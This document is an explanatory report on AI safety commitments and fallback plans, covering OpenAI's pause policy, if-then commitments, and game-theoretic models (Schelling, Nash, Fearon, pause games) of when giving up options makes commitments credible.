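# When refusing fallback plans helps or harms AI safety commitments

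## What does refusing a fallback plan mean?

AI companies and governments make safety commitments, which are public promises about what they will do if an AI system turns out to be dangerous. A company might promise to stop training a model that it cannot make safe, or a group of states might promise to stop together. Such a promise can fail because the company decides it would lose too much by stopping, or because it stops and a competitor builds the same system. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether those who make a promise should prepare for it to fail, and whether preparing openly makes the promise harder to believe.

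OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a promise of this kind. It sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Suppose OpenAI halts, and a competitor with weaker safeguards finishes a similar model a few months later. Should OpenAI have said beforehand what it would do then?

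Something close to the first half of that story happened in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. The company paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The halt was short and partial, so it did not show what OpenAI would have done if a long one had failed to help.

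### Commitment, credibility and trigger

A commitment is a promise or threat about future conduct, made so that others will act on it now. A legislator who trusts OpenAI's promise may put off a bill, and a rival may decide it can slow down without falling behind. A private resolution to halt, however firm, has no such effect because outsiders never hear about it.

A commitment is credible when others believe it because its maker will be better off keeping it than breaking it when the time comes. An executive can make a sincere promise in April and still have reason to break it in August, when a competitor has launched a product and the company's budget assumes steady growth. Listeners therefore have to estimate what the company will want later, and its sincerity on the day of the announcement is weak evidence of that.

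A company that publishes its own rules can also escape them by rewriting them, whether or not the rules mention a way out. OpenAI stated in 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level, and in August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, it announced a further revision. Anthropic (2026), a rival developer, describes its own policy as voluntary, and Firstpost reported that the February 2026 version no longer contained the company's promise to pause.

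The trigger is the event or test result that brings a conditional commitment into force. OpenAI's trigger is a finding that a model has reached the Critical level. To make that finding, an internal group of company leaders weighs the test results and other evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. A trigger can also be something others do. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or slows work on the most capable models whatever its rivals do. In a conditional pause, it does so only if, or only as long as, specified others do too.

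In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that a conditional pause obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. He therefore disputes the view that companies will agree to a conditional pause more readily because it exposes them to less risk.

### If-then commitments

OpenAI's promise is an if-then commitment, a type of commitment that emerged in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development until they are.

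Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons advice. The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is a model that can coach someone without deep expertise to a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person is assumed to have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer with such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep a copy. In practice, Karnofsky adds, it should probably pause development before the model reaches the tripwire.

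Nobody can test a model by having novices build real weapons, so developers mostly use easier tests. A model that fails those is unlikely to manage the real task. Developers also set warning thresholds below the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for a test each time effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, had grown fourfold, and it aimed for a buffer of sixfold growth between the warning threshold and the dangerous level. Because the buffer was larger than the growth between tests, testing should have shown that a model had crossed the threshold before it became dangerous. OpenAI's decision to act when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra follows the same logic.

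Part of the appeal was political. People who thought dangerous models were imminent could expect real safeguards soon, while people who thought them decades away could expect to do little beyond testing. By mid-2024, three leading developers had published detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had pledged to write them. Those companies also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Legislators later borrowed the approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts such company policies among the foundations of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter variant. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation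 before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, even if no warning sign has appeared.

An if-then commitment specifies what a developer will do if a given condition is met, but it doesn't have to cover what happens if the developer stops and the danger arrives anyway. Karnofsky recognized this gap and warned that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

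### Three kinds of fallback

A fallback plan is an alternative prepared in case the first plan fails or is no longer worth pursuing. The term covers three different things, and much of the argument about fallbacks comes from treating them as the same.

An escape clause is a stated way out of the commitment, so a company that uses it as written has kept its word. Karnofsky's sample wording would let a company stop following its rules if someone who does not follow them "is close to building more capable models than ours". OpenAI's clause is narrower. It lets the company lower the safeguards it requires of itself if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than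 the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Karnofsky's version is much easier to use because it requires only a forecast about a rival, while OpenAI's requires a confirmed event.

An endurance plan is preparation for the burden of keeping the commitment. That burden can be considerable. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards in 2026 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. One endurance plan would be to set aside money for a pause. Another is Irving's proposal that a pausing company move its staff to product work and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems behave as intended) instead of dismissing them. The company can then afford a longer pause because it keeps its staff and continues to improve what it sells.

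A failure plan is preparation for limiting the damage if the commitment is kept but does not work, or if others do not cooperate. OpenAI's framework includes one. The company promises to halt work on a model with Critical biological capabilities, and also to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Halting keeps OpenAI's own model from helping anyone make a new pathogen, but it does not affect other developers' models. Vaccines, surveillance and hospital capacity would help no matter whose model was responsible.

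Real proposals mix these. Irving's pause has both an endurance plan and an escape clause, under which training resumes if the pause does not lead others to pause. The evaluation group METR drafted an escape clause with a failure plan attached, which Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer reproduces. It would let a developer continue when others are pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models and it has exhausted the alternatives. Meanwhile, the developer would tell the authorities that its own work was no longer safe and press them to restrain everyone, itself included. A company could also refuse the escape clause and keep the other two plans, by promising to stop with no exceptions, saving money for a long stop, and paying for pandemic defences in case the stop is not enough.

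### Four ways to refuse

"We have no plan B" can describe at least four different acts, and they do not bind the speaker equally.

The strongest way to refuse a fallback plan is to destroy the option. A company that deletes a dangerous model's weights cannot release that model the next day, and Karnofsky's rule against even storing an unsecured model comes close to requiring this. Destruction is rarely final, since the company could train the model again, though that would take time and computing power. Outside inspectors can see that chips have left a building, but weights are a file, so inspectors cannot be sure that no other copy exists.

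A company can instead keep an option and promise not to use it. Anyone can read the promise, and an auditor with enough access can later determine whether the company honoured it. But rivals and governments have to decide whether to rely on the promise before there is any conduct to inspect.

Declining to plan is weaker still, although it can sound more resolute. The option stays open, but nobody has worked out who would decide, what it would cost or which officials to call. When the pressure comes, the company can still improvise what it refused to plan for, though probably badly. Declining to plan binds a company only where the alternative takes so long to prepare that improvising is hopeless.

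The last form of refusal is publicly denying a fallback plan that the company secretly has. While the plan stays secret, the company has its protection and any credibility that comes from seeming to have no plan. If the plan leaks, the company's other promises lose credibility too.

Outsiders cannot tell a company that has no fallback plan from one that is hiding its plan, and routine disclosure does not solve this. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for going ahead, with room to redact, but the list does not include contingency plans. Inside access would help somewhat. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement under which four outside organisations examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, with protocols for on-site work and for discussions with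 employees. Assessors with that sort of access might find a hidden plan if someone widened their task to include looking for one, but they could not prove that no plan exists. A company can prove that it has a plan by showing the document, whereas a company that hopes to gain trust by refusing to plan would find its refusal very hard to demonstrate.

### Two opposed intuitions

People who distrust fallback plans worry about how others will respond to them. When a company announces a pause and publishes its terms for resuming in the same document, its rivals learn roughly how long they have to hold out. A legislator who hears that responsible developers have a plan for getting through an AI race safely may feel less need to stop the race. Preparing a fallback also suggests that whoever made the promise thinks it could fail, and if they visibly expect to fail, everyone else has a reason to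 wait and see. People who hold this view see leaving the alternative unprepared as part of what makes the promise serious.

The opposing intuition includes two objections to a promise without a fallback. The first is that the promise is reckless, because if other developers do not stop, the most careful one has given up its position with nothing else ready, and the outcome depends on the people who worried least. The second is that the promise will be broken. A company that pauses loses revenue, staff and standing, and if it cannot bear those losses it will drop the promise when they arrive, as shrewd listeners will have guessed from the start. A broken promise can also reduce trust in other companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers saw Anthropic's change of policy as a broken commitment, and that some now regarded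 AI companies' safety commitments in general as worthless.

These intuitions conflict less often than the people who hold them suppose, because they mostly concern different kinds of plan. The fear that rivals will wait out a pause is mainly about escape clauses. It hardly applies to endurance plans, since a rival who learns that a company has saved enough to stay paused for two years has less reason to wait. The prediction that a promise will be broken is mostly about the lack of an endurance plan, and the charge of recklessness is about the lack of a failure plan.

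The two sides disagree directly about fallback plans, because the same preparation can look like prudence or like getting ready to race. In late 2026, they disputed whether safety-minded companies and countries should stop unilaterally, even if their rivals kept racing. The writer Scott Alexander supported a global pause but criticised calls to stop alone "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). Vitalik Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan Alexander wanted to keep available was, in practice, a plan to race.

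## When does giving up an option make a commitment more believable?

The idea that a serious promise may require not preparing an alternative is much older than the argument over AI pauses. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that the bargainer with fewer choices is often the stronger one, and that "to burn bridges behind one may suffice to undo an opponent". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled coming up with the idea in graduate school and then seeing it confirmed over five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

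### Burning the bridge

Suppose an army has crossed a river to hold a town. If an enemy attacks, the army would lose 5 by fighting and 2 by retreating over the bridge, so it would retreat. The enemy would gain 3 if the army retreats and lose 1 if it fights, so it attacks because it expects a retreat. If the army first burns the bridge in full view, it will have to fight, and an enemy that expects a battle stays home. The army avoids a loss of 2 by giving up the option to retreat. But if the enemy attacks anyway, perhaps because its general doesn't know the bridge is gone, the army loses 5 instead of 2.

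In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. The limit is now true, because any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept that price.

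The tactic has three conditions:

- The other side sees the act before making its own choice.
- Nobody can undo the act.
- Once the other side has seen it, yielding is its best reply.

To show why timing matters, Schelling imagined two parties who bargain by letter and can each bind themselves absolutely by signing. Either may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if their positions are incompatible, there is no sale. Schelling thought that a party gives up flexibility needlessly when it makes a commitment the other side cannot see.

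Making a commitment irreversible is harder than it looks, even in Schelling's house example. The seller can offer the outsider who took the bet a small sum to cancel it, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the outsider collects nothing. So the bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the outsider is hard to reach or persuade. An AI company that can rewrite its own safety policy doesn't need any outsider's agreement to undo its commitment. A statute or a contract with a regulator would be closer to Schelling's bet.

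The last condition is that the other side must still be able to avoid disaster and must prefer to. If one driver speeds up until stopping is impossible, and the other driver sees this, the second driver has to give way. Schelling used a legal term for this, describing commitment as leaving the other party the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. If two drivers lock their steering at the same moment, neither has that chance, and they will collide.

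Schelling argued that a threat is weaker if the threatened party can see a way for the threatener to back out. A vague trigger also weakens a threat, because once someone has crossed the line, both sides would rather find a reason not to carry it out. OpenAI's trigger has this weakness because it depends on the judgement of company leaders. Schelling recommended defining the line by visible acts and, where possible, dividing one large threat into a series of small ones. An AI company might, for example, promise to cut training by a tenth at each warning sign. Outsiders could then check several times whether the company kept its word before the stakes became extreme.

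The essay also contains examples that favour preparing for the hardship of keeping a commitment. Unions that pool their strike funds have less reason to avoid a strike, and employers can see that. Schelling suggested, half seriously, that the first driver to be visibly insured against every contingency wins the right of way, because that driver no longer has a reason to avoid an accident. In the terms used for AI promises, Schelling's reasoning supports refusing escape clauses and making endurance plans, preferably well-publicized ones.

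### Losing a fallback without gaining a commitment

The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining model appears to give the opposite result. Two parties can divide 100 between them if they agree. If they don't, each gets its disagreement payoff, here 20. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If x is the first party's share, that product is (x − 20)(80 − x), which is largest at x = 50, so each gets half.

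Now the first party gives up its fallback, so its disagreement payoff drops from 20 to 0, and nothing else changes. The product becomes x(80 − x), which is largest at x = 40. The first party's share has fallen by 10, even though it never expected to use the fallback. In general, its share is 50 plus half the difference between its own disagreement payoff and the other party's, so each point of fallback it gives up lowers its share by half a point. This happens because a breakdown would now hurt it more, and the other party can exploit its eagerness to settle.

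Suppose instead that the act fixes the first party's demand at 70, so that it can accept nothing less. The other party must now choose between 30 with an agreement and 20 without one, so it takes the 30. Any fixed demand below 80 would work the same way. A demand of 85 would leave the other party 15, so it would refuse, and the first party would get nothing instead of the 20 it previously had as a fallback.

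Nash and Schelling are talking about different options, so their claims are compatible. The bridge was the army's way of giving in, whereas Nash's disagreement payoff is what a party has left when nobody gives in. In the second example, the whole gain comes from fixing the demand, and the first party would still have received 70 if it had kept its fallback of 20. Losing the fallback makes an unbound party's refusals less believable, because a party with nothing will probably accept an offer of 10 that it could have turned down with 20 in hand.

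"Plan B" can mean either a plan for what to do if talks fail or a weaker deal to accept instead, and this ambiguity explains much of the confusion about pauses. Suppose a government wants a treaty to stop dangerous AI development and, to show it is serious, decides not to prepare defences in case the talks fail. This lowers its disagreement payoff, which is how well off it would be without a treaty. It can still sign a weak treaty, and other governments can press it to accept looser inspections because failure would now hurt it more. If it instead passed a law forbidding its negotiators to sign anything without on-site inspection, it would fix its demand and could still prepare the defences.

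Some acts remove both the option to break a commitment and the fallback if rivals don't make the same commitment. A lab that dismantles its data centres can't easily resume training. This makes its pause firmer, but leaves the lab in a worse position if its rivals keep training. Whether dismantling the data centres helps the lab depends on what its rivals do when they see it happen.

### Three versions of the pause game

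Two labs each decide whether to pause or race. Four outcomes are possible, and how a lab ranks them determines whether giving up options can help. The table shows each lab's payoffs in three versions of this game. Only the order of the payoffs within each row matters for most of the argument. The games are symmetric, so the last two columns apply to both labs.

| Game | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to a race |
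|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Pause | Race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race | Pause |

In the assurance game, both labs fear the technology enough to prefer a joint pause to winning, but each would hate to pause alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab prefers winning to a joint pause and wants to race whatever the other does. In chicken, each lab would still most like to race alone, but a joint race is so dangerous that it would rather lose than take part in one.

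If one lab pauses unconditionally, and the pause meets Schelling's conditions of visibility and permanence, its rival will also pause only in the assurance game. There, the rival gets 4 from pausing and 3 from racing alone, so it pauses, and the first lab gets 4. In the other two games, the rival gets 3 from pausing and 4 from racing, so it races, and the first lab gets 0 or 1, depending on the game.

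In a game of chicken, giving up an option works against safety because it rewards the first lab to lock itself into racing. Its rival then gets 1 for pausing or 0 for racing too, so the rival pauses and the first lab gets 4. Schelling's speeding driver uses the same tactic. Such tactics can serve any goal, so a company could use them to make a promise to race more believable.

A conditional pause works better in theory. "I pause if you do, otherwise I race" limits the rival's choice to a joint pause or a joint race, and the joint pause has the higher payoff in every row of the table. If the rival believes both the promise to pause and the threat to race, it pauses in all three games.

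In the assurance game, the lab would keep its promise to pause if its rival pauses and carry out its threat to race if its rival races, because each is its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat is credible but the promise is not, because a lab whose rival has paused would gain by racing. In chicken neither is credible, because the lab would rather pause alone for a payoff of 1 than join a race for 0, and would want to race if its rival paused. Schelling described a game in which one player has both problems, and observed that this player must make a threat and a promise together, each committing it to the opposite of what it would otherwise do. Irving also doubts that companies would act on ambiguous evidence, which is a problem for a conditional pause even where the payoffs are favourable.

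A great deal therefore depends on which game the labs are in. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people who favour racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a view the paper disputes. Some statements by company leaders fit the assurance game better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". However, such remarks are easy to make, and a lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would also have reason to make them.

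Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to derive the game from its ingredients. They modelled two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work, and assumed that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Four kinds of situation emerged:

- Both states race, mostly when they are close to level and fear each other's lead more than losing control of the technology. This case includes the prisoner's dilemma.
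- Each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in the assurance game.
- Both states pause without any agreement, because they think losing control would be so costly.
- The leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

In the last case, as in chicken, the leader cannot credibly threaten to race, since it would rather pause even while the other continues.

In this model, there is more room for a pause when the prize for winning is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The danger that matters is the one governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues judged that the room for a pause was limited in May 2026 but growing as experts and the public became more worried. If they are right, persuading a rival government that the danger is real could achieve more than giving up any option, because it could turn a prisoner's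 dilemma into an assurance game.

A lab can also be unsure about its rival. Suppose the lab has assurance payoffs and thinks the rival has them too with probability q, and otherwise has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A visible, unconditional pause gives the lab 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Racing gives it 2 in either case, since both kinds of rival respond to racing by racing. Pausing therefore has the higher expected payoff when q is above one half.

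### What changes when the labs move over time

In the table, each lab moves only once, but real labs watch each other for years. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms developing a risky technology. A firm that stops can never restart, so stopping gives up the option to race again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a level of risk at which a firm left racing alone would choose to stop too. The first firm to stop knows its rival will follow, so neither goes past that level. If firms are slow to learn of a stop, the first to stop can't count on its rival responding in time, and both can keep racing to certain disaster. Even fairly good monitoring gives each firm a new reason to wait, because it can confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If each firm also strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, they race to the end.

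Pauses are usually reversible, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up at will. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, slowing to the pace of safety research is worthwhile even without a threat of retaliation. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour alone. In this range, the effect of a unilateral slowdown depends on what the rival is expected to do afterwards. In one worked case, a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that races regardless. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once, so it loses about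 1.5 percent by slowing down and doesn't change its rival's behaviour.

In the middle range, a conditional strategy can keep both firms at the safe pace. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as the other does, and both race forever after any departure. A firm that breaks away gains for a while but then faces a permanent race, which can be bad enough to deter it. This gives each firm a reason to keep its promise to pause if the other does, which it lacked in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

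But firms have to detect cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, since firms develop models internally before releasing them. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead equal to the lag multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe pace. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed development. In the middle range of risk, there may be a maximum lag beyond which pacing breaks down. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, so a company that lets them in makes both its own promises and its rivals' threats more effective.

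### When a company would keep its promise

So far this report has treated a commitment as something a company either makes or fails to make. A published promise is weaker, because the company can break it and accept the consequences. Let R be the company's total loss from breaking the promise, including damage to its reputation, fines, staff who resign in protest and any deposit it forfeits. Let K be what it loses by keeping the promise and staying paused. The company keeps its promise when R is at least as large as K.

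Nobody knows K when the company makes the promise. Suppose K is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and R is 6. Then there is a 60 percent chance that the company will still be paused. An endurance plan that cuts K by a third narrows its range to between 0 and 6.67, which raises that chance to 90 percent. A broad escape clause lowers the chance, because a company that leaves under a clause it wrote beforehand can claim to have kept its word, which makes it harder for critics to condemn. If the clause halves R to 3 and K still ranges from 0 to 10, the chance drops to 30 percent.

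If the rival in the assurance game thinks the first lab will stay paused with probability p, pausing earns the rival 4p on average, while racing earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing therefore earns more on average when p is above two thirds.

| What the company announces | Range of K | R | Chance it stays paused | Does the rival pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain promise | 0 to 10 | 6 | 60% | No |
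| A promise with an endurance plan | 0 to 6.67 | 6 | 90% | Yes |
| A promise with a broad escape clause | 0 to 10 | 3 | 30% | No |
| A promise with both | 0 to 6.67 | 3 | 45% | No |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. An escape clause can deter a rival that might have joined the pause, while a pause fund can persuade it to join. The plain promise, which has neither, looks the most uncompromising of the four, but it doesn't persuade the rival.

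Some escape clauses do less damage than this. OpenAI's clause applies only after a confirmed event at a rival. Suppose such an event happens in a fifth of cases, all with K above 8. With R at 6, the company would have broken a plain promise in all of these cases anyway, so adding the clause leaves the figure at 60 percent. If the event were unrelated to K, the figure would fall to 54 percent. Karnofsky's sample wording is much closer to the broad clause in the table, because a company under pressure can nearly always produce the forecast that wording requires.

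A failure plan does not change R, but it may indirectly lower K. If a pause is hard to bear partly because the company fears what other developers' models will do, having helped pay for pandemic defences may make that fear easier to live with. There is no obvious reason why dropping the plan would make the company more likely to stay paused.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes the same comparison for a different promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It uses the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between tying hands, which adds a penalty for backing down later, and sinking costs, which means spending money now. Only tying hands raises R. Money already spent is gone whether or not the government keeps its word, so it has no effect on the later choice. Spending could still reveal good intentions if only well-meaning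 governments were willing to do it, but an aggressive government would also pay to be left in peace until it was strong enough to attack.

They also point out that the temptation to break the promise grows as the technology becomes more powerful. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country or company with far more powerful AI. In the example above, if the highest possible cost of staying paused rises to 20 while R stays at 6, the chance that the company keeps its promise falls from 60 to 30 percent. The escape clause caused the same drop, but here nobody has weakened the wording. Intentions can also change, since different people may be in charge when the trigger arrives.

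One answer is to put money at stake. States have built bomb shelters to signal that they are ready to fight, and a state that goes to war recovers some of the expense because fewer of its people die. Patell and Guest propose adapting this to promises of restraint. A government would place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its word. A paused company could do the same. In the example, a deposit worth 3 would raise R from 6 to 9 and the chance of keeping the promise to 90 percent, the same result as the endurance plan. The deposit would have to grow as the models improved, and Patell and Guest doubt that any practical sum could match the largest temptations.

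### Can anyone see that an option is gone?

Schelling required a commitment to be visible, and for a time it seemed that even a small error in observing it might make it ineffective. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that the advantage of moving first can vanish when the second player observes the first move with even the slightest error. The result is easiest to follow in the game that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used to test it. A leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses between the same two options. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first in each cell.

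| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader picks S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 4.80 instead of 3.20. The result changes if the follower instead gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is already certain that the leader has chosen S will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and earn 6.40, so S can't be what everyone expects. The only stable outcome in which neither player randomises is for both to play C, as they would if the follower saw nothing. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports a similar collapse when the follower can see the leader's move perfectly but must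 pay a small cost to look.

The restriction to players who never randomise matters a great deal. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) proved that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players do randomise and the outcome is close to the original first-mover outcome when errors are rare. With errors of 1 percent in the game above, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. The follower always believes a report of S, and after a report of C plays S about half the time. The leader's small chance of playing C gives the follower a reason to use the reports, and the risk that the follower won't play S after a report of C keeps the leader from playing C more often. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed that in games with many players, except for unusual combinations of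 payoffs, at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation survives approximately when there is a little noise.

The experiment supported the reply. Huck and Müller had economics students in Berlin play five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice, with twenty leaders at each level of noise. At an error rate of 1 percent, 13 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. At 10 percent, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noisier reports discouraged leaders at first, but more of them learned to commit with practice, which is the reverse of what Bagwell's result predicts. Because the games were simple and the sums small, the results are better evidence against the mathematical worry than for the power of commitments in general.

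Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain why Bagwell's argument should seldom apply outside theory. It needs a follower who, before looking, is completely sure what the leader has done. If the follower has any doubt, for instance about the leader's preferences, even an imperfect report is worth having, and the leader can gain by committing. Labs and governments have plenty of doubt about each other. A rival that thinks a promised pause has a 60 percent chance of lasting will study whatever evidence it can get.

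For safety commitments, small errors in observation matter less than evidence that arrives late, which gives a cheat time to build a lead, or evidence that could never settle the question. Evidence that someone has no fallback plan is of the second kind. Negative claims about AI are difficult to verify even for physical systems. Patell and Guest note that showing a country has no secret dangerous model might require tracking large amounts of computing power across its territory. A fallback plan is even harder to rule out, because it needs no computing power and may be known only to a few executives.

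Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a paused lab has a hidden plan to resume, and that assessors with good access would find such a plan 40 percent of the time. Out of a hundred such labs, fifty would have no plan, and the assessors would miss the plan at thirty of the other fifty. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the chance of a hidden plan only from 50 to 37.5 percent. Even a perfect search would rule out a plan only for that day, because the lab could write one the following week. Not having a plan therefore usually fails Schelling's test of permanence as well as the test of visibility.

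Schelling noticed that when people can't observe what they care about, they often bargain over something they can observe. Employers pay salespeople a commission on sales because they can't measure effort. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. Similarly, a lab that wanted to rule out a quick return to racing could lease most of its training hardware to hospitals and universities for two years. Rivals could read the contracts and check who was using the chips, and the rent would help pay for the pause. The lab could still try to buy back the leases, so it would need many tenants, or tenants with little reason to sell.

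## Can refusing a fallback make disaster more likely?

A lab that has leased out its training hardware for two years can't quickly return to racing, so its rivals have good reason to believe its pause will last. Some of them may keep racing anyway, and the same leases would then prevent the lab from responding.

### Why more believable threats can mean more wars

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) models this problem in military threats. It compares leaders who tie their hands, for instance by making a public vow that voters will remember, with leaders who sink costs, for instance by calling up troops.

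The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* sets out the order of moves. A defender holds a prize that a challenger wants, and each side places its own value on it.

1. The defender chooses the size of its signal, which is a penalty for backing down in one version of the game and an immediate expense in the other.
2. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to make a challenge.
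3. If it does, the defender either gives way or fights.

Fearon allowed for many kinds of defender, but two are enough to show the logic. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a strong defender values the prize at 100 and a weak one at 40, and half of all defenders are strong. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting reduces its payoff by 30 whether it wins or loses. War is therefore worth 20 to a strong defender and −10 to a weak one, while giving way is worth 0. One challenger in five is stubborn and will accept a war to get the prize. The others challenge only if they expect the defender to give way, as they do of any defender that sends no signal.

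Suppose defenders can commit to a penalty of 15 for backing down. A weak defender now prefers war, with a payoff of −10, to backing down, with a payoff of −15. Both kinds of defender will fight, so only stubborn challengers issue a challenge, and war breaks out a fifth of the time.

If defenders can only sink costs, a strong defender has to spend enough that a weak one won't copy it. A weak defender that copied would keep its prize four times in five, which is worth 32 on average. So the strong defender spends 32, and the weak one spends nothing and gives way to everyone.

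| Signal | Strong defender's average payoff | Weak defender's average payoff | Average of the two | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 84 | 30 | 57 | 20% |
| Sunk costs | 52 | 0 | 26 | 10% |

Fearon's general result follows the same pattern. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The penalty applies only if the leader backs down, so even weak defenders can accept one. Ordinary challengers then stay away because weak defenders will now fight, but weak defenders also end up at war with stubborn challengers, when they could otherwise have given way. In this example, a weak defender gains on average from tying its hands until four in five challengers are stubborn, at which point it would be at war 80 percent of the time.

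Nobody in Fearon's model bluffs by sending a signal and then giving way. Strong defenders who sink costs spend enough that weak defenders gain nothing by copying them. Slantchev (2005) explained in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that strong defenders who tie their hands can set the penalty for backing down as high as they like, because they never expect to incur it. A leader who chose a penalty too small to force a fight would therefore look weak. Fearon acknowledged that this result is puzzling, since real leaders do sometimes bluff.

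The danger grows when both sides can give up the option of backing down. In a lecture from *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) considered a leader who would rather concede than fight and who sees a one-in-three chance that the opponent is tough. A public commitment still benefits the leader on average, even though it leads to war a third of the time. If the opponent also commits publicly, the two leaders can end up at war even if both would have preferred to concede. A public threat can also put the opponent's honour at stake, so a rival who would have yielded may refuse.

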